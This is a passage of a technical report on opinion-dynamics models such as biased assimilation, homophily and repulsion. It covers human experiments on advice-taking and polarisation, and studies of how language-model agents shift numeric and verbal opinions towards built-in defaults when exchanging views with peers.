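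Suppose the sources average 0.4. With b = 2 the threshold is 0.6, so an agent that starts at 0.65 moves to 1 even though its sources lean towards 0, while an agent that starts at 0.55 moves to 0. With b = 0.5 the bias is weak, but every agent still ends at about 0.31, further from the middle than the sources' average.

At b = 1, the agent's log-odds change by the same amount every round, so it goes to 1 if s is above 0.5 and to 0 if s is below. (The 2012 preprint gives s itself as the limit of the fixed point, an error that the 2013 journal version corrects.)

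Balanced evidence is closest to the mixed findings in Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment, on which the model is based. With s = 0.5, the sources contribute nothing to the log-odds. An agent at 0.7 then moves away from 0.5 if b is above 1 (strong bias), stays at 0.7 if b = 1 (intermediate bias) and drifts towards 0.5 if b is below 1 (weak bias). Xia, Ye and colleagues (2019) use these terms in *Analysis of a Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics Model with Biased Assimilation* and prove that any positive b leaves the agent further from 0.5 than plain averaging would. Because a weakly biased agent still moves towards 0.5, an experimenter who sees moderation cannot rule out biased assimilation.

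### Two groups with homophily

Theorem 4 (Theorem 3 in the journal version) covers two groups of equal size. All members of the first open at $x_0$, somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and all members of the second open at $1-x_0$. An agent is h times as likely to be connected to a given member of its own group as to a given member of the other, with h above 1. Everyone has the same b, the ties never change, and no evidence arrives from outside. There are three outcomes:

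- If b is at least 1, the first group goes to 1 and the second to 0.
- If b is between 2/(h+1) and 1, the groups settle at $\hat{x}$ and $1-\hat{x}$, where $\hat{x}$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and now depends on b and h.
- If b is below 2/(h+1), both groups end at 0.5.

The log-odds form shows where the two boundaries come from. By symmetry the groups stay mirrored, so if the first is at x, the mean opinion its members read is

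$$m = \frac{h\,x + (1-x)}{h+1}$$

Near 0.5, log-odds are roughly proportional to the distance from 0.5, and the distance of m from 0.5 is $\frac{h-1}{h+1}$ times that of x. Each round therefore multiplies the first group's log-odds by about

$$b + \frac{h-1}{h+1}$$

This exceeds 1 when b is above 2/(h+1), and a small disagreement then grows. If b is below 1, the growth is limited, because m never exceeds h/(h+1) and so the peers never add more than ln h to the agent's log-odds. Once those log-odds are large, the share the agent loses each round is more than the peers add. If b is 1 or more, the agent loses nothing, and the opinions go to the extremes. The theorem as printed includes b = 2/(h+1) in the case where disagreement persists, but the proof implies that the gap still closes at that value, though very slowly.

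The theorem assumes no self-weight. Since self-weight changes neither the fixed points nor the direction of movement, the same three outcomes follow whenever all agents have the same finite $w_{ii}$.

With h = 3, the lower boundary is at b = 0.5. If one group is at 0.7 and the other at 0.3, members of the first group read a mean of (3 × 0.7 + 0.3)/4 = 0.6. With b = 0 they adopt 0.6. With b = 0.3 their new log-odds are 0.3 × 0.847 + 0.405 = 0.66, which corresponds to an opinion of also about 0.66. With b = 1 they move to about 0.78, above every opinion in the network.

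At b = 0.75 the groups settle near 0.99 and 0.01. The theorem classes this as persistent disagreement, but it is also polarisation, because the gap has grown from 0.4 to 0.97. Dandekar and colleagues note that disagreement in this middle range grows whenever $x_0$ is below $\hat{x}$. For groups starting at 0.7 and 0.3 with h = 3, that is true for any b above about 0.52. Polarisation can therefore begin at little more than half of b = 1, the value at which opinions reach the extremes completely.

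Homophily lowers the boundary further. In Golub and Jackson's example, a person has nine friends of her own type and one of the other. If the two types are equally numerous, h = 9, and disagreement near the middle grows once b exceeds 0.2. Under plain averaging, the same homophily only delays agreement. If agents drop ties to opponents during the discussion, h rises and the boundary falls, so a group that was heading for agreement can begin to separate.

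### Openings that do not mirror each other

The consensus at 0.5 depends on opening opinions that mirror each other exactly. Xia and colleagues studied networks in which every agent can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries. They prove that for any positive b, agreement at 0.5 is unstable, meaning that slight departures from it can grow. Agreement at 0 or at 1 is stable.

In the two-group example, moving the second group's opening from 0.30 to 0.31 is enough to change the result:

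| b | First group after one round (openings 0.7 and 0.3) | Final opinions from 0.7 and 0.3 | Final opinions from 0.7 and 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | both 0.50 | both 0.505 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | both 0.50 | both 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.88 and 0.12 | both 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

With b = 0.3 and the uneven openings, the groups first move closer together, to about 0.58 and 0.54 after ten rounds. Both then rise to near 0.97 after twenty. Weak biased assimilation therefore predicts agreement at an extreme in most cases, rather than a compromise. A model whose default view is near 1 would produce much the same drift.

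The row for b = 0.6 is even more misleading. After six rounds the groups stand at 0.81 and 0.26, further apart than they began, but the second group later reverses and follows the first to 1. A five-round experiment would show polarisation among agents that were heading for consensus.

Xia and colleagues also prove that complete polarisation, with some agents at exactly 0 and the rest at exactly 1, is unstable on all such networks if every b is positive but below 1. They conclude that a weakly biased group is unlikely to end up polarised. The example shows the limit of that conclusion, since 0.99 and 0.01 are not exactly 1 and 0. Near a mirrored fixed point, each round multiplies a small shift of both groups in the same direction by

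$$b + \frac{\hat{x}(1-\hat{x})}{m(1-m)}$$

where m is the mean opinion that the first group reads at that point. With h = 3, this factor falls below 1 once b exceeds about 0.63, so from there on the disagreement survives small imbalances.

Dandekar and colleagues prove that when b is at least 1, the two groups go to opposite extremes even if opinions differ within each group, provided that every agent starts on its group's side of 0.5 and more than 1/(2h) away from it. With h = 3, that means all opinions start above 0.67 in one group and below 0.33 in the other. The connected-pairs measure can fall if some connected agents started far enough apart, but the all-pairs measure reaches its maximum because half the agents end at 0 and half at 1.

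### Unequal bias and evidence from outside

If one group is more biased than the other, the less biased group tends to adopt the more biased group's view. Suppose the first group in the example has b = 1 and the second has b = 0.3, and they again start at 0.7 and 0.3. The second group moves to 0.34, 0.40, 0.49 and then 0.60, and eventually joins the first at 1. If both groups had b = 1, they would polarise completely. Predictions based on the average b of a mixed population could therefore be wrong.

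The model does not treat either answer as correct. When a question does have a right answer, each round of reasoning may add some evidence for it. Suppose this evidence adds 0.25 to everyone's log-odds each round, enough to move an undecided agent from 0.50 to 0.56. At b = 0.75, both groups would then end at 1 instead of separating to 0.99 and 0.01. Modest but steady evidence can therefore prevent polarisation, so the model's predictions apply most directly to questions on which agents have nothing new to discover.

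### Small debates and other networks

Theorem 4 also assumes that agents mostly read their own side, but in many debates between language models, every agent reads all the others. With two agents on each side, each reads one ally and two opponents. If the sides open at 0.7 and 0.3, an agent at 0.7 reads a mean of 0.43, and the gap grows only if b exceeds about 1.32. With one agent on each side, the peer's log-odds are the negative of the agent's own, so without self-weight the new log-odds are b − 1 times the old ones, and the gap grows only if b exceeds 2. A two-agent debate that ends in agreement is therefore weak evidence against biased assimilation, because with a bias of 1.5, two segregated groups would polarise but this pair would still agree.

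Xia and colleagues similarly find that polarisation depends on the network. When every agent reads every other, complete polarisation is unstable at b = 1 but stable above it, as long as each side has at least two members. In a star, where all agents read only a central one, every divided state is unstable at b = 1. In simulations with random starting opinions and b well above 1, they saw polarisation on complete, random and small-world networks but not on stars or simple chains.

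### Movement away from opponents

Under biased assimilation, an agent never treats a peer's support for a claim as evidence against it. Other models add repulsion, in which an agent moves away from a peer it disagrees with strongly. In a rule by Jager and Amblard that Starnini and colleagues describe, agents move towards peers whose opinions are within a set distance of their own, move away from peers beyond a larger distance, and ignore those in between. Repulsion can push opinions outside their initial range even when agents treat evidence without bias.

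Chen, Tsaparas and colleagues, in *Opinion dynamics with backfire effect and biased assimilation*, combine repulsion with similarity weighting. They object to two features of Dandekar and colleagues' rule: an agent's opinion changes even when all its peers share it exactly, and an agent at 0 or 1 never moves. In their alternative, opinions run from −1 to 1, and agent i gives peer j the weight

$$w_{ij} = \beta\,y_i\,y_j + 1$$

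in an otherwise ordinary average. Here β is the strength of "entrenchment". Peers on the same side get extra weight, and mild opponents get less. If β times the product of two opposing opinions is below −1, the weight becomes negative and the agent moves away. The rule cuts off any result outside the scale, and sends an agent straight to the extreme on its own side if the total weight is zero or negative.

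When all the weights are positive, this is an average and opinions stay in their range. Polarisation in the model therefore comes from the negative weights rather than from what this report calls biased assimilation. For two camps at $y_0$ and $-y_0$, Chen and colleagues prove that opinions go to opposite extremes if β exceeds $1/y_0^2$ and reach consensus if β is smaller. The result holds on any connected network with two-way ties of equal strength and a self-weight equal to the strength of one tie. Opinions of 0.7 and 0.3 are 0.4 and −0.4 on this scale, so the threshold is 6.25. With β = 7, two agents that read each other move to about 0.75 and 0.25 in one round.

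When opening opinions vary, the theorem guarantees polarisation only if β exceeds one over the square of the opening opinion closest to zero. This can be far more than is needed. Chen and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of opinions for the members of a karate club, a small real network. The guarantee would have required a β of around 10,000, but polarisation usually began below 5 and always by 7.

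Alidou, Baligács and Hazła (2025), in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, study agents with opinions on several topics at once. Two agents move closer if their opinions are positively correlated across topics and further apart if the correlation is negative. They call this rule biased assimilation too, although it makes agents move apart when they disagree. They prove that opinions polarise into two opposite groups, however many topics there are.

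Repulsion and biased assimilation can both produce a negative realised weight, but for peers at different distances. For example, under biased assimilation with b = 2 and no self-weight, an agent at 0.7 moves up to 0.89 after reading a peer at 0.6, stays at 0.7 after reading one at 0.3, and falls to 0.38 after reading one at 0.1, so it moves away from the nearby peer and towards the distant one. Under Chen and colleagues' rule with β = 7, the same agent moves towards the peer at 0.6, to about 0.64, and away from the peer at 0.1, to 1. Showing an agent peers at several distances can therefore distinguish the two explanations, while showing it a single disagreeing peer often cannot.

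## How people weigh other people's opinions

The models rest on different assumptions about how people respond to other people's opinions. Psychologists have measured these responses directly, usually by recording a person's opinion before and after a single exchange.

### The weight people give to advice

In a typical advice-taking experiment, a person estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion, and called this egocentric discounting.

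*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports that students gave their own estimates more weight than other students' estimates. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with their own estimate and one drawn at random from a pool of other students' estimates, and gave a final estimate. They could earn a bonus for accuracy. On average, they gave the other student's estimate a weight of 0.27 and their own a weight of 0.73. In over 95% of cases, the final estimate lay between the other two, as it must if students were averaging them.

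The advisers were about as accurate as the students, so the students had little reason to favour themselves so heavily. Yaniv calculated that the best weight on advice, given the true dates, would have averaged 0.44. The students did take some account of how much they knew, as the better-informed half gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the rest gave it 0.33. Even at these low weights, advice cut the average error from 56 years to 45.

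*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards an adviser's opinion when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it was good. They therefore gave slightly more weight to their own opinion even when the adviser was apparently good.

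These averages combine different kinds of response. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. People most often compromised between their own estimate and the adviser's, but they also often kept their own unchanged, and in some studies they did so more often than they compromised. They seldom adopted the adviser's estimate outright. In a repeated discussion, people who occasionally kept their own estimate would only slow agreement, but a few who never changed theirs could prevent it.

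Most of this evidence comes from low-stakes laboratory experiments. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) uses data from a Norwegian television game show and suggests that such experiments may not accurately represent how people take advice in public when the stakes are high.

### Distant and disliked sources

Yaniv ran two further experiments to test whether people give less weight to advice that is far from their own estimate. In the first, with 48 people, the advice again came from real estimates. In the second, with 76 people, a computer created the advice by adding years to the person's estimate or subtracting years from it.

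| Source of advice | Person's knowledge | Weight on near advice | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estimates | High | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Real estimates | Low | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Computer | High | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computer | Low | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The better-informed people gave distant advice less weight, as similarity weighting predicts, but they did not ignore it, whereas a bounded-confidence model predicts that they would. In the computer version, near advice was about 18 years from their own estimates and far advice about 72, so the weights imply that far advice moved their estimates more, by roughly 17 years compared with 6 for near advice.

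Some older persuasion experiments point to a stronger effect of distance. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* reports that opinion change in these experiments rose with distance only up to a point and then fell. The results may differ because a persuasive message gives people an argument to reject, while Yaniv's advisers supplied only a number.

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, tested whether people shift their opinions away from sources they strongly disagree with or dislike. In their first experiment, 89 sociology students gave opinions from 0 to 100 on several issues. They then saw one other person's opinion on an issue and gave their own again. Over 617 such exchanges, students moved further towards the source the more they disagreed with it. The fitted curve implies that a student 50 points from the source moved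 about 10 points towards it, and one 80 points away moved about 17. Both moved about a fifth of the distance, a realised weight of about 0.2, so there is no sign of similarity weighting or repulsion in this experiment.

Students who agreed exactly with the source moved away from it by about 4 points on average. Strong biased assimilation can produce movement away from close peers and towards distant ones. However, a student who agrees exactly with the source cannot move any closer, so any random change in the second answer counts as movement away. Distinguishing biased assimilation from random change would require checking whether these students moved towards their own side's extreme.

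In the second experiment, 100 students exchanged opinions with real partners in the laboratory. In some rounds, Takács and colleagues tried to make the partner unlikeable, for example by revealing that the partner had defected in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain at the other's expense. After first seeing the partner's opinion, students moved away from it in 8.7% of these exchanges and 7.4% of ordinary ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both conditions, about 58% did not move.

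The attempt to create dislike had only a small effect. On a scale where 50 was neutral, students rated their partners' likeability 57 out of 100 in these rounds and 60 in the others. The experiment is good evidence that disagreement alone does not repel people, but weaker evidence about how they respond to someone they dislike.

### Repeated discussion

An experiment with one exchange cannot separate self-weight from anchoring, because a person's current opinion is still their opening opinion. Separating them requires several rounds or a full discussion.

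Friedkin and Johnsen tested their model on small groups. Members recorded their opinions before and after discussing an issue, then divided a fixed number of chips among the group, including themselves, to show who had influenced their final opinion. With weights based on these chips, the model predicted the final opinions well. But members assigned the chips after the discussion, and some may have kept more for themselves because they knew their opinions had barely changed. The good fit shows that the model can describe such groups, but it is weaker evidence that attachment to initial opinions caused the remaining disagreement.

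Takács and colleagues also found that students moved much less after a second message than after the first. Anchoring could explain this, but so could plain averaging, because the first exchange had already narrowed the gap.

### Biased evaluation of evidence

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, tested how people respond to evidence rather than to a bare opinion. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with strong and consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One compared murder rates in neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which method supported which conclusion,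 so that a general preference for one method could not explain the results.

Students first read a summary of a study's result and rated how far it had changed their views. They then read about the study's methods, along with criticisms and replies. Finally, they rated the study's quality and persuasiveness, and rated their change of view again. All ratings ran from −8 to 8.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and very similar materials. Positive numbers in the table mean support for the study that found deterrence, or for the death penalty itself.

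| Average rating | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in quality between the studies | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| Difference in persuasiveness | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.1 | −2.2 |
| Reported change in own view, both studies combined | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

In both experiments, people thought the study that agreed with them was better. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found a likely reason: people spent longer examining arguments against their beliefs and tried harder to refute them, and so judged them weaker.

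In the 1979 experiment, the effect on reported opinions appeared only after students read the details. After the summaries alone, both sides reported moving in the direction of each result. After reading the methods and criticisms, supporters of the death penalty reported that even the study against deterrence had moved them 0.7 points towards it. In 2014, the two sides already reported moving apart after the summaries.

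Guess and Coppock point out that someone can think a study is poor and still change their mind a little because of it. The ratings are therefore strong evidence of biased evaluation, but not of polarisation.

### Whether opinions actually polarise

The evidence for polarisation in the 1979 experiment is students' own reports of how their views had changed. When people are asked how far their views have moved, they may partly be restating which side they are on. A more direct method is to ask for their opinion before and after they read the evidence and compare the two answers.

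In four studies using essays on controversial issues, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial biased assimilation, and people reported becoming more extreme on capital punishment. Dandekar and colleagues cite this work as reproducing the original finding, but Guess and Coppock write that no replication using the direct measure, including this one, found polarisation.

Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, are less categorical. They conclude that some people move from a moderate position to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but infrequently. Others start neutral and adopt a moderate position, which Kuhn and Lao do not count as true polarisation. The two accounts are compatible if some people polarise, but too few to affect the average.

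Kuhn and Lao also suggest that people's views may change because they think about the topic rather than because they read new evidence. The original experiment could not test this, because every student read the mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock consider this lack of a control group the experiment's main flaw.

They therefore ran three experiments that assigned information at random, on gun control (2,122 people), the minimum wage (1,169) and capital punishment (686). The last two counts are the corrected figures from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Of 24 estimated effects on supporters and opponents, 23 were in the direction of the information, although many were small. In the capital punishment experiment, replacing two reports against deterrence with two in favour raised both supporters' and opponents' belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale.

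These results count against backlash, in which information moves people the opposite way. They are a weaker test of Dandekar and colleagues' rule, because under that rule too, an agent that hears more support for a claim ends up with a higher opinion of it than if it had heard less. The rule's distinctive prediction is that when bias is strong, balanced evidence drives opposing sides further apart than no evidence would.

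The minimum wage experiment tests that prediction. Some people saw one video in favour of a higher minimum wage and one against, while others saw two neutral videos about wage rules. Guess and Coppock's estimates imply that the opposing videos raised the preferred minimum wage by about 60 cents among opponents of an increase and 49 cents among supporters, so both sides moved in the same direction. On a seven-point question about raising the minimum wage, both sides became slightly less favourable, but neither change was statistically significant.

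One result does suggest that opinions spread out. The standard deviation of the preferred wage was $4.28 among people who saw opposing videos by the two older presenters, compared with $2.77 among those who saw the neutral videos. Guess and Coppock note that this could happen without backlash if the videos affected some people more than others. The wider spread does not show that each side moved further towards its own extreme.

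Reading a report is also different from arguing with an opponent, and Guess and Coppock suggest that evidence might still drive people apart in hostile disputes. Organised discussion usually doesn't drive people apart. *Deliberative Distortions?* examines 21 Deliberative Polls, in which citizens discuss public issues in small groups. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, opinions became very slightly more alike and more moderate.

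### A baseline for comparison

An agent would differ from most people in these experiments if it gave 90% of the weight to a peer of unknown quality, or if it regularly moved away from peers whose views were far from its own. Rating supporting arguments as stronger would not be enough to set it apart.

| Tendency | Typical finding in people | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-weight | about 0.5 to 0.75 after one piece of advice | strong |
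| Anchoring | fits small discussion groups | moderate, because it is hard to separate from self-weight |
| Similarity weighting | weight sometimes falls with distance, with no clear cut-off | mixed |
| Biased evaluation of evidence | people rate agreeable evidence as better | strong |
| Polarisation after mixed evidence | common in self-reports, rare in direct measurements | weak |
| Movement away from distant or disliked sources | 7 to 9% of exchanges, with no clear effect of dislike | weak |

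## How a language model moves after hearing one peer

Takács and colleagues found that people moved away from another person's opinion in about 7 to 9% of exchanges. Dhayalkar measured the same thing in eight language models, and six moved away more often, in 13 to 24% of exchanges. This movement could come from strong biased assimilation or from a default behaviour of the model, and interpreting these experiments is largely a matter of distinguishing the two.

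### Every pairing of two opinions

The eight models came from four families, and each was tested on 45 claims: 15 true ones (octopuses have three hearts), 15 popular myths (bats are blind) and 15 with no settled answer (humans will land on Mars before 2040). For each claim, Dhayalkar assigned the model one of seven opinions from 0.05 to 0.95 and showed it a peer holding one of the same seven opinions, covering all 49 pairs.

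The peer's message came in four wordings. One gave only an estimate, one described the peer as highly confident, and one had the peer admit to guessing. The fourth added filler to the plain estimate, to separate the effect of confidence from that of length. Each model went through 8,820 exchanges. Dhayalkar also ran 315 trials per model that asked for a new estimate without showing a peer, which brings the total across all models to 73,080 measurements.

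| Model | Left the range of the two opinions | Left it against the model's own drift | Moved away from the peer | Average drift on true claims | Average drift on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% | 38% | 22% | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 10% | 19% | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22% | 9% | 8% | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 13% | 22% | +0.07 | −0.03 |
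| Gemma-3-4B | 34% | 8% | 13% | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 5% | 24% | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 4% | 14% | +0.19 | −0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 9% | 5% | +0.05 | −0.08 |

An agent leaves the range between the two opinions if it moves away from its peer or overshoots it. An agent at 0.8 that reads 0.4 moves away if it ends above 0.8 and overshoots if it ends below 0.4. The share that moved away covers only exchanges between opinions at least 0.30 apart, because the realised weight becomes unstable when the gap is small. Drift is the change in the average of two opinions when each agent reads the other.

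No averaging rule can produce any of these escapes. With one peer, an average has the form

$$x_i' = (1-w)\,x_i + w\,x_j$$

and solving for w gives $(x_i'-x_i)/(x_j-x_i)$, which is the realised weight. An update is therefore an average only if its realised weight lies between 0 and 1. Below 0, the agent would have to give the peer a negative weight. Above 1, it would have to give itself one. Dhayalkar treats overshooting as something that better-chosen parameters could fix, but the rule forbids negative self-weight just as it forbids negative weight on a peer.

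Similarity weighting does not help, since it only changes the size of w. Anchoring does not help either, because in a single exchange the agent's opening opinion is also its current one. The argument that guarantees agreement under averaging also fails once updates can leave the range. If an update can land up to δ outside the range, the gap between a group's highest and lowest opinions can grow by up to 2δ in a round.

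The first column may still overstate how erratic the models are. In 7 of the 49 pairs the two opinions are identical, so the range is a single point and almost any change falls outside it. Those pairs could account for up to 14 percentage points of each figure, which would be well over half of the total for Qwen2.5-3B. Small shifts also complicate the comparison with people. About 58% of Takács and colleagues' students repeated the same number and so counted as not having moved, whereas a model's average over a hundred possible answers nearly always shifts slightly.

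### Drift without a peer

When Dhayalkar asked the models to reconsider without showing them a peer, they often changed their estimates anyway. The stricter count in the table includes only escapes that went against this drift, and it is much lower for every model. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures imply that well over half of the movements away from peers would not meet the stricter count. The control is imperfect, since a request to reconsider may suggest that the first number was wrong, but it shows that much of the apparent repulsion does not depend on what the peer said.

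A default can produce this pattern by itself. If an agent moves a share α of the way to its peer and a share β of the way to a default m, its realised weight is

$$\alpha + \beta\,\frac{m-x_i}{x_j-x_i}$$

Suppose the default is 0.9, β is 0.5 and α is 0, so neither agent's opinion affects the other. Two agents that start at 0.2 and 0.8 then move to 0.55 and 0.85. Their realised weights are 0.58 and −0.08, so the first agent appears to have been persuaded by its peer and the second repelled.

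The average drifts in the table also suggest an influence other than biased assimilation. Dandekar and colleagues' rule treats a claim and its opposite alike. If an agent at 0.8 moves up by some amount after reading 0.4, an agent at 0.2 moves down by the same amount after reading 0.6. Dhayalkar's grid contains the mirror image of every pair, so under that rule alone the movements would average to zero. Llama instead rose by 0.19 on true claims and fell by 0.09 on false ones, as one would expect if it drew on what it learned in training. The two smallest Qwen models rose about equally on true and false claims, which looks more like a tendency to agree with any claim they are shown.

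Agents could still show biased assimilation in addition to the drift. A peer at 0.5 gives the clearest test, because it offers equal support and opposition. Strong biased assimilation would push agents at 0.2 and 0.8 further from 0.5. Drift towards a default of 0.9 would raise both, and averaging would draw both towards 0.5. The grid includes these pairs, but Dhayalkar reports movement away from peers only as a total for each model, which combines the three patterns.

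The same problem affects other reports of repulsion. *A Large Language Model-Driven Agent-Based Modeling Framework with Multi-Round Communication* (2026) simulated opinions about vaccines. Varying the prompts made agents less likely to move away from their neighbours, but they still did so in 29.6% of cases. The study attributes this to agents resisting opinions extremely different from their own. But agents would also move away from their neighbours if they were drifting towards a default opinion that lay in the opposite direction, and the more distant the neighbours, the more this would look like rejection.

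### Groups of twelve

Dhayalkar next put 12 copies of a model in a network for eight rounds, and each agent read one neighbour per round. The networks were complete, ring-shaped, star-shaped or "small-world", meaning mostly local with a few long-range links. The eight models were tested in 640 such groups, and each group discussed one of four claims in the plain wording. Dhayalkar then replayed each group's encounters from the same starting opinions, using an averaging rule that gave the neighbour a weight of 0.5.

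The gap between the highest and lowest opinions widened in 6 to 26% of rounds, depending on the language model, which never happens under averaging. This departs from the classical models, but a gap that widens in one round may close in the next. Dhayalkar does not compare the final gap with the opening one, so the result does not show polarisation.

The groups' final averages depended mainly on the model. On the two false claims, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that humans use only 10% of their brains, Gemma-3-4B groups finished at an average of 0.79 and Llama groups at 0.14. Changing the network but keeping the same model shifted the final average on these claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model shifted it by up to 0.82.

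The averaging rule predicted single steps better than final opinions. Its error one round ahead was 1.3 to 4.1 times that of a rule fitted to the model's own grid. Over several rounds the errors accumulated in one direction. Groups of Qwen2.5-3B lowered their opinion of a false claim, while the averaging rule predicted they would stay near their opening average. A better weight might have improved the single-step predictions, but no weight would have let the rule predict that the whole group would drift below its lowest opening opinion.

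### Ten thousand simulated agents

Running the models themselves in much larger groups would have cost too much, so Dhayalkar turned each model's grid into a function by filling in the values between measured points, and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. The 1,620 runs for each model varied the network, the claim, the average opening opinion and the number of immovable agents.

The network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average opinion. This is not very surprising, because when agents average with randomly chosen neighbours, connectivity mostly affects how fast they agree, and their final average stays close to the opening one. Unlike with averaging, however, the opening opinions often had little effect either. For the two smallest Qwen models and Llama, populations that opened at an average of 0.3 ended in almost the same place as those that opened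 at 0.7. For four others, a difference of 0.1 in the opening average left a difference of only about 0.02 to 0.05 at the end. Qwen2.5-3B, which drifted least, came closest to the averaging pattern.

Dhayalkar explains this with a simple model in which every round adds the same small amount to the population's average until it reaches 1. A drift of 0.02 per round would carry a population from 0.3 to 0.9 in 30 rounds. Assuming a constant drift is too simple, because a pull towards a default weakens as agents approach it. Populations of Gemma-3-4B ended at about 0.8 in the plain wording, not at 1. A single average drift also doesn't predict the result for every claim. Qwen2.5-7B drifted slightly down on the 15 false claims overall, but in 83% of its simulated runs on the two false claims, the population ended up believing them.

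The wording of messages also had large effects. When the network, opening opinions and encounters were identical, switching between the four wordings changed the final average by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model, and by 0.85 in the most extreme case. Populations of Qwen2.5-3B ended at 0.30 when peers sounded certain and at 0.61 when they sounded unsure. Some of these differences were too small to detect in single exchanges and became visible only after many rounds.

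These simulations do not test the prediction about two like-minded camps. Dhayalkar varied the type and density of the network, but not whether agents with similar opinions were connected. Without such homophily, even Dandekar and colleagues' rule often leads to agreement, so the finding that network structure had no influence is weak evidence about what would happen in a segregated population.

### Immovable agents without camps

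In some runs, Dhayalkar fixed up to 10% of the agents at 0.95. If the other agents updated by averaging, with a weight of 0.5 on the neighbour, then with 10% of the agents fixed, those who started at 0.5 would reach about 0.85 after 30 rounds and eventually 0.95. In the simulations, adding the fixed agents moved the population's average by at most 0.15.

Immovable agents made consensus less common but did not split opinions into two camps. Dhayalkar counted a run as consensus if the standard deviation of opinions ended below 0.12. Raising the share of immovable agents from zero to 10% cut the consensus rate from 91% to 17% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 100% to 0% for Llama. The effect was smaller for Gemma-3-4B, whose rate fell from 100% to 83%.

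A default opinion can explain this combination. Suppose that each round, agents move half of the way to a neighbour's opinion and a fifth of the way to a default of 0.3. With 10% of the population fixed at 0.95, the others settle at an average of 0.43. An agent at that average jumps to about 0.66 after reading a fixed agent, and then the default and its other neighbours pull it back down. Opinions across the whole population stay scattered, with a standard deviation of about 0.18, but no second group is large enough to count as a camp.

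The thresholds also contribute. If 10% of agents sit at 0.95 and the rest sit at 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.135, which fails the test for consensus. Dhayalkar's test for polarisation requires more than 20% of agents on each side, so the immovable agents could not have met it unless other agents adopted their view.

### Two agents in conversation

Dhayalkar's agents exchanged only numbers. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of agents argue in words about 12 topics, from climate change and abortion to whether pizza is better than sushi. They used six models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, two versions of Mixtral, GPT-4o-mini and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast.

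The researchers assigned each agent an opinion by having the model write a short monologue from that point of view and placing it in the agent's standing instructions. The two agents then exchanged three-sentence messages for five rounds. After each round, the researchers asked each agent how much it agreed with a statement and with its negation, on a scale from −2 to 2, then removed the questions from its context. They ran 25 conversations for each combination of opening opinions on each topic.

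They modelled each change of opinion as the sum of an interaction and three biases:

$$\Delta x_i = \alpha\,(x_j-x_i) + \beta_1\,(m-x_i) + \beta_2\,(2-x_i) + \beta_3\,(x_1(0)-x_i)$$

The first term draws an agent towards its partner. The term with $\beta_1$ draws it towards m, the model default for the topic, and the term with $\beta_2$ draws it towards agreeing with any statement. The fourth term, which Brockers and colleagues call anchoring, applies only to the agent that speaks second. It draws that agent towards the first speaker's opening opinion, whereas anchoring in Friedkin and Johnsen's model draws an agent towards its own. Each of the four effects fades at its own rate as the conversation goes on.

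Asking about both a statement and its negation separates a model's default from a tendency to agree with any statement. When "Vaccinations are necessary" becomes "Vaccinations are not necessary", the default pushes the answer in the opposite direction, but the tendency to agree still raises it. This tendency was about as strong as the default in Llama, negative in Qwen, and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok.

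In five of the six models, the two agents moved closer together, mostly in the first round or two. On most topics they converged near the answer the model gave when it was assigned no opinion. For climate change, the fitted default was about 1.85 for both Llama and Qwen, or 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. In every model, the default alone explained more of the variation in opinion changes than any other single term, and interaction usually came second.

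Convergence is therefore poor evidence that the agents persuaded each other, since a shared default would close the gap even if α were zero. In some conversations, an agent had already taken the default view instead of its assigned one before the first message. Brockers and colleagues give an example in which Llama was meant to oppose vaccination strongly, but it declined that position in its monologue and opened at 1.99 instead of −2.

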